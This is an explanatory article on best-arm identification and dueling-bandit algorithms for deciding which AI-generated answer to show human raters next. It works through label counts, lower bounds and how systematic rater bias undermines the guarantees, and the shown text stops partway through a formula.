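# Best-arm identification for allocating human raters among close AI outputs, and what systematic rater bias does to its guarantees

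## What is best-arm identification, and why use it to assign human raters?

Best-arm identification is the problem of finding which of several options has the highest average value when each measurement is noisy and takes time or money. Statisticians studied it in the 1950s under the name "ranking and identification". The present name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a model in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and decides, one pull at a time, which machine to play next. Each option is called an *arm*.

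The same problem arises when a language model writes several answers to one prompt and someone wants to know which is best. Each answer is an arm, and each pull is a *label*, meaning a human rater's score for one answer or choice between two. At each step, we must decide which answer to show the next rater.

The choice matters because raters are expensive. In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2022) used crowdworkers to find the passages that best answered a search query. They collected more than 10,000 judgments at nearly 36 cents each. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how a company might choose between AI-assisted service set-ups. Their illustrative prices are one cent for a language model's score and 20 cents for a human review.

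### Where the labels go

Four answers to the same prompt might have true approval rates of 0.70 for A, 0.68 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.40 for D. The true approval rate is the share of yes/no labels that would be "yes" if raters made no systematic mistakes. It represents *target quality*, the quantity that the labels should measure, such as whether an answer is correct and useful. An answer's *gap* (Δ) is the best answer's target quality minus its own. This is 0.02 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.30 for D.

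A single yes-or-no label carries little information, and the average of n labels has a standard error of a little under 0.5/√n. A rough rule is to collect enough labels on two answers that the gap between them is twice the standard error of the difference. Telling A from D then takes about 20 labels on each, A from C about 180, and A from B about 4,300. Splitting labels evenly until A can be told from B therefore takes about 4,300 labels on each of the four answers, or some 17,000 in total, and half of those go to C and D. Dropping D after 20 labels and C after 180 would reduce the total to about 8,800, saving roughly $3,000 at 36 cents per label. Real procedures need more labels than this because nobody knows the gaps beforehand, but the proportions are about right.

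All of the saved judgments come from the weaker answers. The close call between A and B takes as many judgments as before, and if those were the only two answers, there would be little to gain from adaptive allocation. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, showed that for two arms with yes/no outcomes, an even split is close to optimal in most cases. Close calls between whole models also take many judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports that if raters prefer one model's answers 56% of the time, detecting that preference nine times in ten takes about 731 judgments. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, typically collects 500 or fewer for a pair. Lee also proved that when the difference between two models shows up about equally on all kinds of prompt, no way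 of spreading the judgments over prompts helps much.

Adaptive allocation works better with many arms. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) treat each competing translation system as an arm, and each additional human-scored text from that system as a pull. They replayed 290,000 existing human scores from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, covering 37 contests with about 15 systems each. They measured agreement with the ranking from the full data, weighted heavily towards the top places, with 1 as perfect agreement. An even split averaged 0.924, while sampling each system in proportion to one over its current rank averaged 0.951, as good as a greedy rule with access to the true ranking. Because the scores already existed, raters could not react to the new allocation. The improvement is modest, but it was enough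 to change practice. WMT (2026) announced that raters would judge every submitted system this year, with weaker systems coming up less and less often as results arrive.

An arm in that work is a whole system. The passage data of Yan and colleagues is closer to the case of single answers, since each arm was one candidate reply to one question. For the query "Who is Jaffe?" the pool held 92 passages, and two of the five best were short biographies of different actors called Jaffe. Such near-ties are normal among good answers. An older source of data is the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest, where website visitors rate captions as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) describes one week's contest with 9,061 captions, each rated about 155 times under an even split, for about 1.4 million ratings in total. Its experiments count "somewhat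 funny" and "funny" as approval, so each caption is an arm with an approval rate. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (2017) had already used ratings from other weeks to compare how fast several bandit algorithms bring the best caption into the top five.

### Two versions of the goal

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a procedure for this problem as three rules. A sampling rule selects the next arm based on the results so far, a stopping rule determines when to stop collecting data, and a recommendation rule selects the winner. The sampling rule varies by algorithm. The definition of success depends on which of two settings applies.

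In the *fixed-confidence* setting, the user chooses a tolerable error probability δ, say 0.05. The procedure can collect as many labels as it needs, but it must identify the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true means are. A good procedure needs few labels on average, but the user doesn't know the total cost in advance. In the *fixed-budget* setting, the number of labels is set in advance, and the aim is to make the probability of a wrong pick as small as possible. For example, a budget of $1,000 buys about 2,800 labels at 36 cents each. How reliable the pick is then depends on the gaps between the true means, which are unknown.

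Both definitions require one arm to be strictly best, and both count picking B as the same error as picking D, even though B is only 0.02 worse than A. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) instead allows a tolerance ε. A procedure succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns an arm whose mean is within ε of the best. With ε = 0.03, either A or B is acceptable, so the 4,300-label comparison is unnecessary.

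### Why not simply maximise reward?

Most of the bandit literature is about limiting losses while learning, rather than identifying the best arm. The model goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on medical trials, in which a doctor wants to learn which treatment works while healing as many patients as possible. Each patient given the worse treatment is a loss. The usual measure of that loss is *cumulative regret*, the sum over all pulls of the difference between the best arm's mean and the mean of the arm pulled. An algorithm with low cumulative regret quickly settles on the arm that looks best and rarely pulls the others.

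Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast the doctor with a cosmetics firm testing several formulas for a cream. The firm finishes testing before it starts selling, so only the formula it finally sells matters, and a poor result during testing does no more harm than a good one. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, make the same point about a company that tries out versions of its website before committing to one.

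Labelling is like the cream. A rater who reads answer D costs the same as a rater who reads answer A, and nobody suffers because D was bad. What counts is the quality of the final pick, which Bubeck and colleagues measure by *simple regret*: the best arm's mean minus the mean of the arm that the procedure recommends. They proved that the two aims conflict. If an algorithm guarantees cumulative regret of at most order f(n) after n pulls, then for any three or more yes/no arms with distinct means (none equal to 1) there is an ordering of the arms under which its expected simple regret is at least

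(Δ/2) · exp(−D · f(n)),

where Δ here is the smallest gap and D a constant that depends on the arms. The best reward-maximising algorithms have f(n) = ln n, and putting that into the formula gives a simple regret that shrinks no faster than a power of n. A plain even split achieves exponential decay. The reason is intuitive enough: a reward-maximiser gives the runner-up only about ln n pulls, too few to make sure that it really is the runner-up. The result concerns large n, and Bubeck and colleagues also found that reward-maximising rules can beat an even split when the number of pulls is small or moderate. For the long comparison between A and B, though, an algorithm built for reward is the wrong tool.

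### What a label consists of

A label can differ from the target quality of an answer in two ways, and the rest of the subject turns on keeping them apart:

label = target quality + bias of that output + zero-mean noise

or, for answer i, Y = qᵢ + bᵢ + ε.

*Noise* is the part of a label's error that averages to zero over many labels of the same answer. It is large with yes/no labels. A's mean is 0.70, so an approval, scored 1, is 0.30 above it and a rejection, scored 0, is 0.70 below it. *Systematic bias*, bᵢ, is the part that does not average out, so the average label on answer i converges to qᵢ + bᵢ, its *observed mean*.

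Yan and colleagues name two reasons why raters disagree, honest differences of opinion and plain mistakes. Even random mistakes can cause systematic bias as well as noise. Suppose that one label in ten is a coin flip from a rater who is not reading. A's observed mean falls from 0.70 to 0.68 and D's rises from 0.40 to 0.41. This bias is mild, since it shrinks every gap by a tenth and leaves the order unchanged.

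A bias that all answers share does no harm to a ranking. The difference between two observed means is

(qᵢ + bᵢ) − (qⱼ + bⱼ) = (qᵢ − qⱼ) + (bᵢ − bⱼ),

and if bᵢ = bⱼ the last bracket vanishes. Raters who are lenient by 0.05 across the board would put the four answers at 0.75, 0.73, 0.65 and 0.45, with the same winner and the same gaps. Only the absolute level is wrong, which matters to someone who asks whether the best answer is good enough to use. The same cancellation appears in the standard model for learning from pairwise choices, where the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between two underlying scores. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing that the data could reveal, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out.

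Shared bias cancels only if it affects every arm equally, and uneven sampling can prevent this. In the model of Zouhar and colleagues, a score is the system's quality plus the text's difficulty, which is the same for all systems, plus noise. When they presented easy texts first, the systems that got more labels also got harder texts, and the accuracy of rank-based sampling fell from 0.951 to 0.849. Estimating each text's difficulty and correcting for it raised accuracy to 0.903. With a single prompt, the same problem arises if a strict rater happens to label mostly A while a lenient one labels mostly B. Assigning raters to answers at random makes their differences in strictness act as noise.

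*Differential bias*, the difference bᵢ − bⱼ, does not cancel. Ao and colleagues include it in their model of language-model judges through a bias term that may vary across configurations and cases. In the example, suppose that raters overrate B by 0.05 because it is longer, and judge the other three answers without bias.

| Answer | Target quality | Gap Δ | Bias | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
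| A | 0.70 | – | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.02 | +0.05 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |

### What the theorems require of labels

The standard guarantees rest on three conditions about the samples, plus a fourth that enters once the samples are human labels:

- Labels are independent: one label on an answer carries no information about the random error in the next.
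- Labels on the same answer are identically distributed, from the first to the last.
- Labels lie in a known range, usually 0 to 1.
- The mean label on an answer equals its target quality.

Human ratings satisfy the boundedness assumption because approvals and rating scales have a minimum and a maximum. Even-Dar and colleagues rely on this assumption when they apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded samples can plausibly stray from its true mean. A procedure can use that limit to decide when it can safely eliminate an arm.

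Independence is harder to achieve. Each pull of a slot machine is a fresh draw, but a rater who judges the same answer twice will mostly repeat the first verdict, so Yan and colleagues require a different person for each repeat of a comparison. That limits the number of labels a close pair can get, and 4,300 separate raters for one answer would be hard to find. Dependence between labels can only lower the effective sample size, so Lee's figures, which assume independent judgments, are best cases.

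Labels can be identically distributed even when raters disagree. If each label comes from a rater drawn at random from one fixed pool, differences between raters only add noise. The labels stop being identically distributed if the pool or the rating standard shifts during the work. Zouhar and colleagues warn that adaptive allocation can itself shift the standard, because raters see better outputs as the weak systems drop out and may start to score more harshly. They leave this problem to the design of the rating protocol.

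The fourth condition hardly appears as an assumption in the bandit papers, because they define the best arm as the one with the highest mean and have no separate measure of quality that could disagree with it. Experiments with human labels often do the same. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* takes the share of favourable clicks as the ground truth about a caption, and Ao and colleagues define the outcome they care about as the verdict of a human audit. This is reasonable for jokes, since a caption is funny if people find it funny. But an answer to a medical or legal question can please raters and be wrong, so for those questions the condition is a factual claim about the raters, that bᵢ is zero or at least the same for every answer.

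## How do the algorithms choose the next label, and how many labels do they need?

The fixed-confidence algorithms keep a running average for each answer and calculate how far it could still be from the answer's true mean. They spend the next label on an answer whose uncertainty could still change the winner. Suppose for now that raters have no systematic bias, so the true means in the example are the target qualities: 0.70 for A, 0.68 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.40 for D.

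### Why small gaps take so many labels

If one label has variance σ², the average of n independent labels has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. The earlier rule of thumb asked for a gap of twice the standard deviation of that difference. With a general multiple z it becomes

Δ = z · σ√(2/n), so n = 2z²σ²/Δ².

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the labels needed on each answer. The other two quantities do little to reduce this number, because the variance of a yes/no label is usually not far below its maximum of 0.25, and z depends only on the error probability that the user will accept.

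The algorithms work with guaranteed intervals instead of standard errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n labels between 0 and 1 lies α or more away from its mean with probability at most 2·exp(−2nα²). The means of A and B are 0.02 apart, so their intervals separate only when each extends no more than 0.01 to either side. If the four answers share δ = 0.05 equally, each interval may fail with probability 0.0125, and

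n = ln(2/0.0125) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 25,000 labels per answer.

Cutting δ to a tenth of its value would raise this by about 45%, whereas cutting the gap by the same factor would raise it a hundredfold.

The figure of 25,000 assumes a single check of the data. An algorithm that stops as soon as the intervals separate has to check them after every label, and each check is another chance for a random fluctuation in the averages to end the search too early. It needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the mean with a stated probability, so that sampling can stop at any time. The simplest way to build one gives the check after t labels a share of δ proportional to 1/t², since those shares add up to a finite total. A half-width of 0.01 then takes about 148,000 labels per answer, compared with about 37,000 for ten checks planned in advance.

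Tighter bounds avoid most of the extra labels. Kaufmann and colleagues bounded how far a running sum can ever stray from its expected value, and derived a stopping rule for two arms whose threshold grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of t. Applied to A and B alone with δ = 0.05, their rule stops after roughly 49,000 labels in total. That is again about 25,000 per answer, but this rule checks the results after every pair of labels.

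### Successive elimination

The simplest adaptive algorithm is the successive elimination of Even-Dar and colleagues:

1. Collect one label on every answer that is still in the running.
2. Compute the averages and the half-width αₜ = √(ln(cKt²/δ)/t), where K is the number of answers at the start, t the number of labels each survivor has, and c a constant greater than 4.
3. Drop every answer whose average is at least 2αₜ below the highest average.
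4. Repeat until one answer is left.

Step 3 drops an answer when its interval no longer overlaps the leader's. With the one-look Hoeffding widths, it would drop D after about 110 labels per answer, C after about 1,000 and B after about 25,000. The total is about 52,000 labels, 98% of them for A and B, compared with 101,500 for an even split at the same precision.

Even-Dar and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns the best arm and the number of labels is at most a constant times

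Σ ln(K/(δΔᵢ)) / Δᵢ², summed over all arms but the best.

The 1/Δᵢ² comes from step 3, which eliminates an answer with gap Δᵢ by the time αₜ has shrunk to Δᵢ/4, as long as each average is within αₜ of its mean. The bound doesn't cover the remaining runs, in which the algorithm makes a mistake. If unlucky early labels eliminate A, later labels can't bring it back, and the algorithm may need many more labels to choose among the others.

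### LUCB

Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, designed an algorithm without permanent eliminations. They called it LUCB, for lower and upper confidence bounds. After one label on every answer, each round goes as follows:

1. Find the leader, the answer with the highest average.
2. Find the challenger, the answer among the others whose interval reaches highest.
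3. Stop and return the leader if the top of the challenger's interval is less than ε above the bottom of the leader's.
4. Otherwise collect one label on each of the two.

A wrong pick is most likely to come from these two answers. Early on, D can be the challenger because it has few labels and therefore a wide interval. Each label narrows that interval, and soon D's upper limit falls below B's. From then on, nearly all labels go to A and B. The half-width also contains a term that grows slowly with the number of rounds, so an answer's interval gradually widens until that answer gets another label.

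The cost of LUCB depends on a sum that recurs throughout the field:

H = Σ 1/Δᵢ², summed over all arms, with the smallest gap standing in for the best arm's own.

In the example, the smallest gap is 0.02, so A and B contribute 2,500 each to H, C contributes 100 and D about 11. H is therefore about 5,100, and A and B again account for 98% of it. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues proved that when ε is small compared with the gaps, the expected number of labels, including runs that end in a wrong pick, is at most of order H·ln(H/δ). The proof gives a constant of 292, which would put the example at about 17 million labels, so the theorem shows how the number of labels scales but can't be used to set a budget.

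### The step that every guarantee needs

The correctness proofs of both algorithms rest on the statement that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its true mean at every look. When this holds, A's true mean lies below the top of A's interval, and B's true mean lies above the bottom of B's. A's mean is higher than B's, so A's interval can never lie entirely below B's. The algorithm therefore never eliminates A, and if it stops when one interval lies above all the others, that interval must be A's.

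Even-Dar and colleagues call this statement their main argument. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues use it in reverse. If LUCB returns an arm more than ε worse than the best, then either that arm's average was so high that its interval missed the true mean, or the best arm's average was so low that its interval missed the true mean.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove their stopping rule correct for any sampling strategy, so the sampling rule affects only how many labels are needed. A labelling team can therefore skip the answer the algorithm recommends, for example when the right rater is off duty, and keep the guarantee, provided that its choices depend only on labels it has already seen.

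The intervals surround the observed mean, so systematic bias undermines this step. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) considers the case where some samples come from an arbitrary source of error, and states that existing algorithms "will not necessarily work" there.

### The fewest labels that could be enough

Could a cleverer algorithm separate A from B cheaply? Kaufmann and colleagues proved that it could not. Their bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q), which for yes/no labels is the average evidence, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, that one label provides for approval rate p over approval rate q when p is the true rate. For means μ₁ > μ₂ ≥ … and δ ≤ 0.15, any algorithm that meets the fixed-confidence requirement on every problem has

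expected labels ≥ [1/KL(μ₁, μ₂) + Σ 1/KL(μᵢ, μ₁)] · ln(1/(2.4δ)),

where the sum runs over all arms but the best.

The proof compares two possible worlds. The first has the four answers as described, and the second differs only in B's approval rate, which is slightly above 0.70. A valid algorithm must name A with probability at least 0.95 in the first world and at most 0.05 in the second, so it needs enough evidence to distinguish them. Only labels on B provide that evidence, at an average of 0.00094 units each. The algorithm needs ln(1/(2.4 · 0.05)) ≈ 2.12 units, which requires at least 2,250 labels on B.

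Repeating the argument with C or D raised above A gives 94 and 11 labels, respectively. For A itself, the nearest world with a different winner is one where A falls just below B, so the best arm's term contains the smallest gap and requires about 2,280 labels on A. The total is about 4,600. When the means are close, the divergence is roughly Δ²/(2σ²), so the bracket becomes 2σ²H, which is why H keeps appearing.

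Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, found a stronger lower bound on the number of labels by considering alternatives in which several means change at once. If A drops and B rises until they cross near 0.69, each moves only half as far as it would alone, and the change is harder to detect. Let wᵢ be the share of labels that answer i receives. For a set of means λ with a different winner, the average evidence per label against it is Σ wᵢ·KL(μᵢ, λᵢ), and the hardest set to rule out is the one that minimizes this sum. Garivier and Kaufmann choose the shares that make the minimum as large as possible, and call the reciprocal of that largest value T*. They proved that the expected number of labels is at least T* · kl(δ, 1 − δ), where kl is the KL divergence between yes/no outcomes with probabilities δ and 1 − δ.

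In the example, T* is about 4,300 and the floor at δ = 0.05 is about 11,500 labels, or $4,100 at 36 cents each. The best allocation gives 49.4% of the labels to each of A and B, 1% to C and 0.1% to D. The earlier rough total of 8,800 labels is below the floor because that calculation treated the gaps as known. Kaufmann and colleagues show that, for two answers with equal normally distributed noise and a very small δ, the best procedure that isn't given the gap needs four times as many labels as a classical sequential test that is given both means and only has to determine which mean belongs to which answer.

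The savings from adaptive allocation are therefore confined to the weaker answers, however clever the algorithm.

### Track-and-Stop

If the best shares that achieve T* were known, one could label in those proportions. The Track-and-Stop algorithm of Garivier and Kaufmann estimates them along the way. After every label, it computes the best shares for the current averages and labels the answer furthest behind its target, but after t labels in total, any answer with fewer than √t − K/2 labels goes first. Without this rule, an answer with an unlucky start could get a target share close to zero and never recover.

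To decide when to stop, the algorithm compares the leader with each rival. It finds the set of means that best fits all the labels with the leader ahead, and the set that best fits them with the rival level or ahead. It stops when, for every rival, the first set's log-likelihood exceeds the second's by more than ln(2t(K − 1)/δ). It can pick a worse answer only if the labels fit better, by that margin, with that answer ahead. Garivier and Kaufmann proved for yes/no labels that the probability of this ever happening is at most δ, whatever the sampling rule. They also proved that the expected number of labels, divided by ln(1/δ), approaches T* as δ goes to zero, a limit no algorithm can improve on.

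At δ = 0.05 the limit is still some way off, because the ln t in the threshold outweighs the ln(1/δ). In their simulations, Garivier and Kaufmann found that a threshold of ln((ln t + 1)/δ), lower than their proof allowed, was still stricter than necessary. The rough totals for the example, with the observed averages set to their true values, are:

| Procedure or bound | Labels in total | Status |
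|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of Garivier and Kaufmann | 11,500 | No valid algorithm averages fewer |
| Track-and-Stop, lower threshold | 23,000 | Not covered by the 2016 proof |
| Rule of Kaufmann and colleagues for A and B alone | 49,000 | Proved |
| Elimination, Hoeffding intervals | 52,000 | Allows for one look only |
| Track-and-Stop, proved threshold | 69,000 | Proved |
| Even split, Hoeffding intervals | 101,500 | Allows for one look only |

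Much of the difference in how many labels the algorithms need comes from the stopping rule. Garivier and Kaufmann simulated four yes/no arms with means 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40 at δ = 0.1, averaging over 3,000 runs. Track-and-Stop took 4,052 draws. A version of LUCB with intervals tailored to yes/no data took 8,437, and an elimination algorithm with the same kind of intervals took 9,590. When the elimination algorithm used the likelihood test instead, it took 4,516, even though it still sampled all surviving arms equally.

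Equal sampling did worse in the other scenario, where one arm had mean 0.30 and four had means between 0.18 and 0.21. The best arm there should get 34% of the draws and the runner-up 25%. Elimination with the likelihood test took 3,078 draws, compared with 1,406 for Track-and-Stop. Two close answers well ahead of the rest, like A and B, should get almost equal shares, so a team that alternates between them and uses a good stopping rule needs very few extra labels.

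### When the number of labels is fixed

With a fixed budget, the algorithm must choose an answer when the labels run out, even if the evidence is inconclusive. The usual method is sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) introduced in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. For K answers, it divides the budget equally over log₂K rounds, rounded up. In each round it spreads the labels evenly over the remaining answers, then drops the half with the lowest averages. It picks the last answer left.

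Sequential halving splits a budget of 10,000 labels for the four answers into two rounds of 5,000. In the first round, each answer gets 1,250 labels, enough to remove C and D with near certainty. In the second, A and B get 2,500 each. If the final comparison uses only the second-round labels, the risk of picking B is about 6%, the same as under an even split of the whole budget. Pooling the labels from both rounds gives A and B 3,750 each and lowers the risk to about 3%. The advantage grows with the number of answers. With 16 answers and 40,000 labels, an even split still gives each answer 2,500, while sequential halving gives the two finalists 9,375 each over four rounds.

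Sequential halving needs no information about the gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that several earlier fixed-budget algorithms required H as an input, but nobody knows H before the labels are collected. Karnin and colleagues proved that sequential halving comes within a doubly logarithmic factor (the logarithm of a logarithm) of the lower bound. However, the user gets a pick with no measure of how reliable it is. If A and B differed by 0.002 instead of 0.02, the same 10,000 labels would identify the better one only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

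The theory is also less complete for a fixed budget. In the fixed-confidence setting, Track-and-Stop matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. *Open Problem* (2023) poses the problem of finding a comparable optimum for a fixed budget. Later work has tended to compare algorithms by their worst case over all possible means, relative to a chosen measure of difficulty, which is a weaker standard than being best on every problem. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that, for two yes/no arms, the best fixed-budget procedure needs fewer labels than the best fixed-confidence one for the same small error probability. The fixed-confidence procedure can stop early, but this doesn't save enough labels to offset the extra ones it needs to certify its answer.

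### Labels that come in batches, or late

Most of these algorithms choose one or two labels at a time, but labelling teams usually send out work in batches. *PAC Best Arm Identification Under a Deadline* (Thananjeyan, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2021) studies the batched case, where the algorithm has a limited number of rounds and decides in each round which arms to sample and how often.

In the example, a few rounds would be enough. Suppose the team plans three checks and widens the Hoeffding intervals to allow for them. It could collect about 140 labels on each answer and drop D, bring the other three up to about 1,240 each and drop C, then bring A and B up to about 31,000 each. The total is about 63,000 labels in three batches. A team that doesn't know the gaps could double the number of labels per answer from one batch to the next, but it would collect more labels than it needs.

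Late labels can bias the algorithm's averages if the delay depends on what the label says. For example, if raters take longer over answers that they end up rejecting, the labels that have arrived are too favourable, and the average is too high until the rest come in. If the delay is unrelated to the label's content, the algorithm just works with slightly old averages. Ao and colleagues extend their confidence sequences to late human audits in the November 2026 version of their work on AI-assisted service set-ups.

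Labels from an earlier project can narrow the starting intervals, but they can also mislead if the old means differ from the new ones. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, proved that without a known limit on that difference, no algorithm can both save new labels whenever the old data help and, whenever they mislead, do as well as a method that ignores them.

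### Accepting any answer close to the best

Every algorithm needs many labels to separate a close pair, so the usual remedy is *ε-good identification*, which accepts any answer within ε of the best. LUCB's stopping rule already includes this tolerance. Even-Dar and colleagues add it to successive elimination by letting the algorithm stop once each of the k remaining answers has on the order of ln(k/δ)/ε² labels, and return the one with the highest average.

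With ε = 0.03, LUCB can stop when the top of B's interval is less than 0.03 above the bottom of A's. If the averages are near their true values, this happens at a half-width of about 0.025 instead of 0.01, which takes about 4,100 labels each for A and B instead of 25,000. C and D together need fewer than 300. On the one-look calculation, the total falls from about 52,000 labels to 8,400, or from nearly $19,000 to $3,000. The lower bound also falls, from 4,600 labels for finding the exact winner to about 1,100 for the corresponding ε-good version, which Kaufmann and colleagues derive.

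Adaptivity still matters when a tolerance is allowed. An even split that must work for any set of gaps needs half-widths of ε/2 on every answer, which takes about 11,300 labels on each of the four, or 45,000 in total. Even-Dar and colleagues also proposed median elimination, which drops the worse half of the arms in each round and needs at most on the order of (K/ε²)·ln(1/δ) samples. No algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case, but median elimination has large constants. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, its first round alone would take about 340,000 labels on every answer.

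The tolerance ε limits how many labels each near-tie needs, but doesn't eliminate them. In the bound of Even-Dar and colleagues, an answer with a gap above ε adds about 1/Δᵢ² to the label count, and an answer within ε adds about 1/ε², before logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.03, each near-tie adds about 1,100, however small its gap, so a pool with dozens of nearly equal answers still needs many labels.

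Exact ties make a tolerance necessary. Two answers may say the same thing in different words and have the same approval rate. The gap is then zero, 1/Δ² is infinite, and an algorithm that must identify a single winner has no finite bound on the number of labels it needs. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) adapts Track-and-Stop to accept any of several tied best arms using as few labels as possible, but the user must specify in advance how many arms are tied, which someone choosing among a model's answers rarely knows. It is easier to set a tolerance by deciding how large a difference in approval would justify collecting more labels.

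## What changes when raters compare two outputs instead of scoring one?

A rater who sees two answers side by side can notice small differences that would not show up in separate scores. Yan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which assessors compared two items faster and more accurately than they graded single ones. But each label now describes a pair, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. Four answers form 6 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

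Bandit researchers call this the *dueling bandit* problem. In each round, the algorithm picks two answers, i and j, and a rater chooses the better one. The unknowns are the win probabilities pᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is the chance that a random rater prefers i to j. They form a square matrix with pⱼᵢ = 1 − pᵢⱼ, since one answer's win is the other's loss. The number of comparisons a pair needs depends on its *margin*, pᵢⱼ − ½. By the earlier rule of two standard errors, it takes about 100 comparisons to tell a 60% win rate from an even split, 400 for 55% and 10,000 for 51%.

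### The Bradley–Terry model

Most work on learning from human preferences assumes that the whole matrix comes from one score per answer. In the *Bradley–Terry model*,

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the score of answer i. A score difference of 0 gives a win rate of 50%, 0.2 gives 55% and 3 gives 95%. For 100 answers, the model replaces 4,950 unknown probabilities with 100 scores, so comparing A with C also provides information about A and B. The scores describe what raters prefer, so a bias towards longer answers, for example, enters θ along with target quality.

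*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys assumptions weaker than Bradley–Terry. One is *strong stochastic transitivity*: if i is better than j and j is better than k, then i's margin over k is at least as large as i's margin over j and j's margin over k. Every Bradley–Terry matrix has this property, but real votes may not. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a cycle in Chatbot Arena votes on a vision task, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

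### Which answer is the best one?

With cycles, it is no longer obvious what "best" means. There are three common definitions:

- The *Condorcet winner* beats every other answer in more than half of the comparisons. There may not be one.
- The *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other answers. There is always at least one, but several may tie.
- The *Borda winner* has the highest average win probability against the other answers.

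These can disagree even without a cycle. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, give an example with three arms, here called X, Y and Z:

| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| Y | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.05 | – | 0.125 |

X beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet and Copeland winner. Y is the Borda winner because it beats Z more often than X does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same answer would win by all three criteria, since the answer with the highest score has the best chance against every opponent. Given the other two win rates, X would have to beat Z 96% of the time to fit the model.

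If the aim is to show users one answer, the Condorcet winner, X, seems the better choice here because most raters prefer it to Y. The Borda winner also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Without Z, X would win under every definition, so adding a weak answer can change which strong answer wins.

The Borda winner is easier to find, however. To sample an answer, the algorithm compares it with a random opponent. This gives a yes/no label whose mean is the answer's Borda score, so all the algorithms for single scores apply. The algorithm must keep drawing opponents from the full pool, because an average against the survivors changes whenever an answer is eliminated. An algorithm that looks for the Condorcet winner this way also has to eliminate cautiously. Deb and colleagues point out that dropping every answer whose average is clearly below the highest would eliminate X in their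 example, even if the averages were exact. Their algorithm for such matrices removes only the lowest-scoring answer at each step.

### How many comparisons does a Condorcet winner need?

Showing that an answer beats every rival proves that it is the Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner is known to exist, showing that every rival loses to at least one other answer is also enough.

Showing that each rival loses to some other output can take far fewer comparisons than showing that X beats every rival. Suppose X beats Y 51% of the time and Z 60% of the time, while Z beats Y 70% of the time. The number of comparisons needed for each pair grows in proportion to one over the squared margin above 50%, which is 10,000 for X against Y, 100 for X against Z and 25 for Z against Y. Showing that X beats both rivals takes 10,100 of these units, while showing that Y loses to Z and Z loses to X takes 125.

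Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, designed an algorithm that exploits this. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs no more than the cheaper of the two routes. The direct route costs ln(1/δ) times the sum of 1/margin² over the winner's rivals, the same form as H for single scores. The indirect route has two costs:

- Certification: for each losing answer, about ln(1/δ)/m² comparisons to confirm that it loses to a chosen opponent by margin m.
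- Exploration: about K/(s·m²) comparisons to find such an opponent among K answers, if s of them beat the losing answer by at least m. For the hardest answer, this cost also grows with ln(1/δ).

If an opponent beats an output by a large margin, it takes few comparisons to show that the output is not the best, but finding that opponent can take many comparisons if there is only one. Saad and colleagues proved matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can avoid this trade-off.

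The indirect route doesn't help under strong stochastic transitivity, because no opponent beats an answer more reliably than the winner does. If answers differ only along one scale of quality, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a close call between the top two takes as much rater effort as before.

A simpler bound comes from Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*. Their algorithm runs a knockout tournament in which raters compare two answers until the confidence interval for the win rate excludes 50%. The Condorcet winner is likely to win all its matches, and the order of the losers doesn't matter, so cycles among them do no harm. The expected number of comparisons is at most of order

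(K/m²) · (ln(1/δ) + ln(1/m)),

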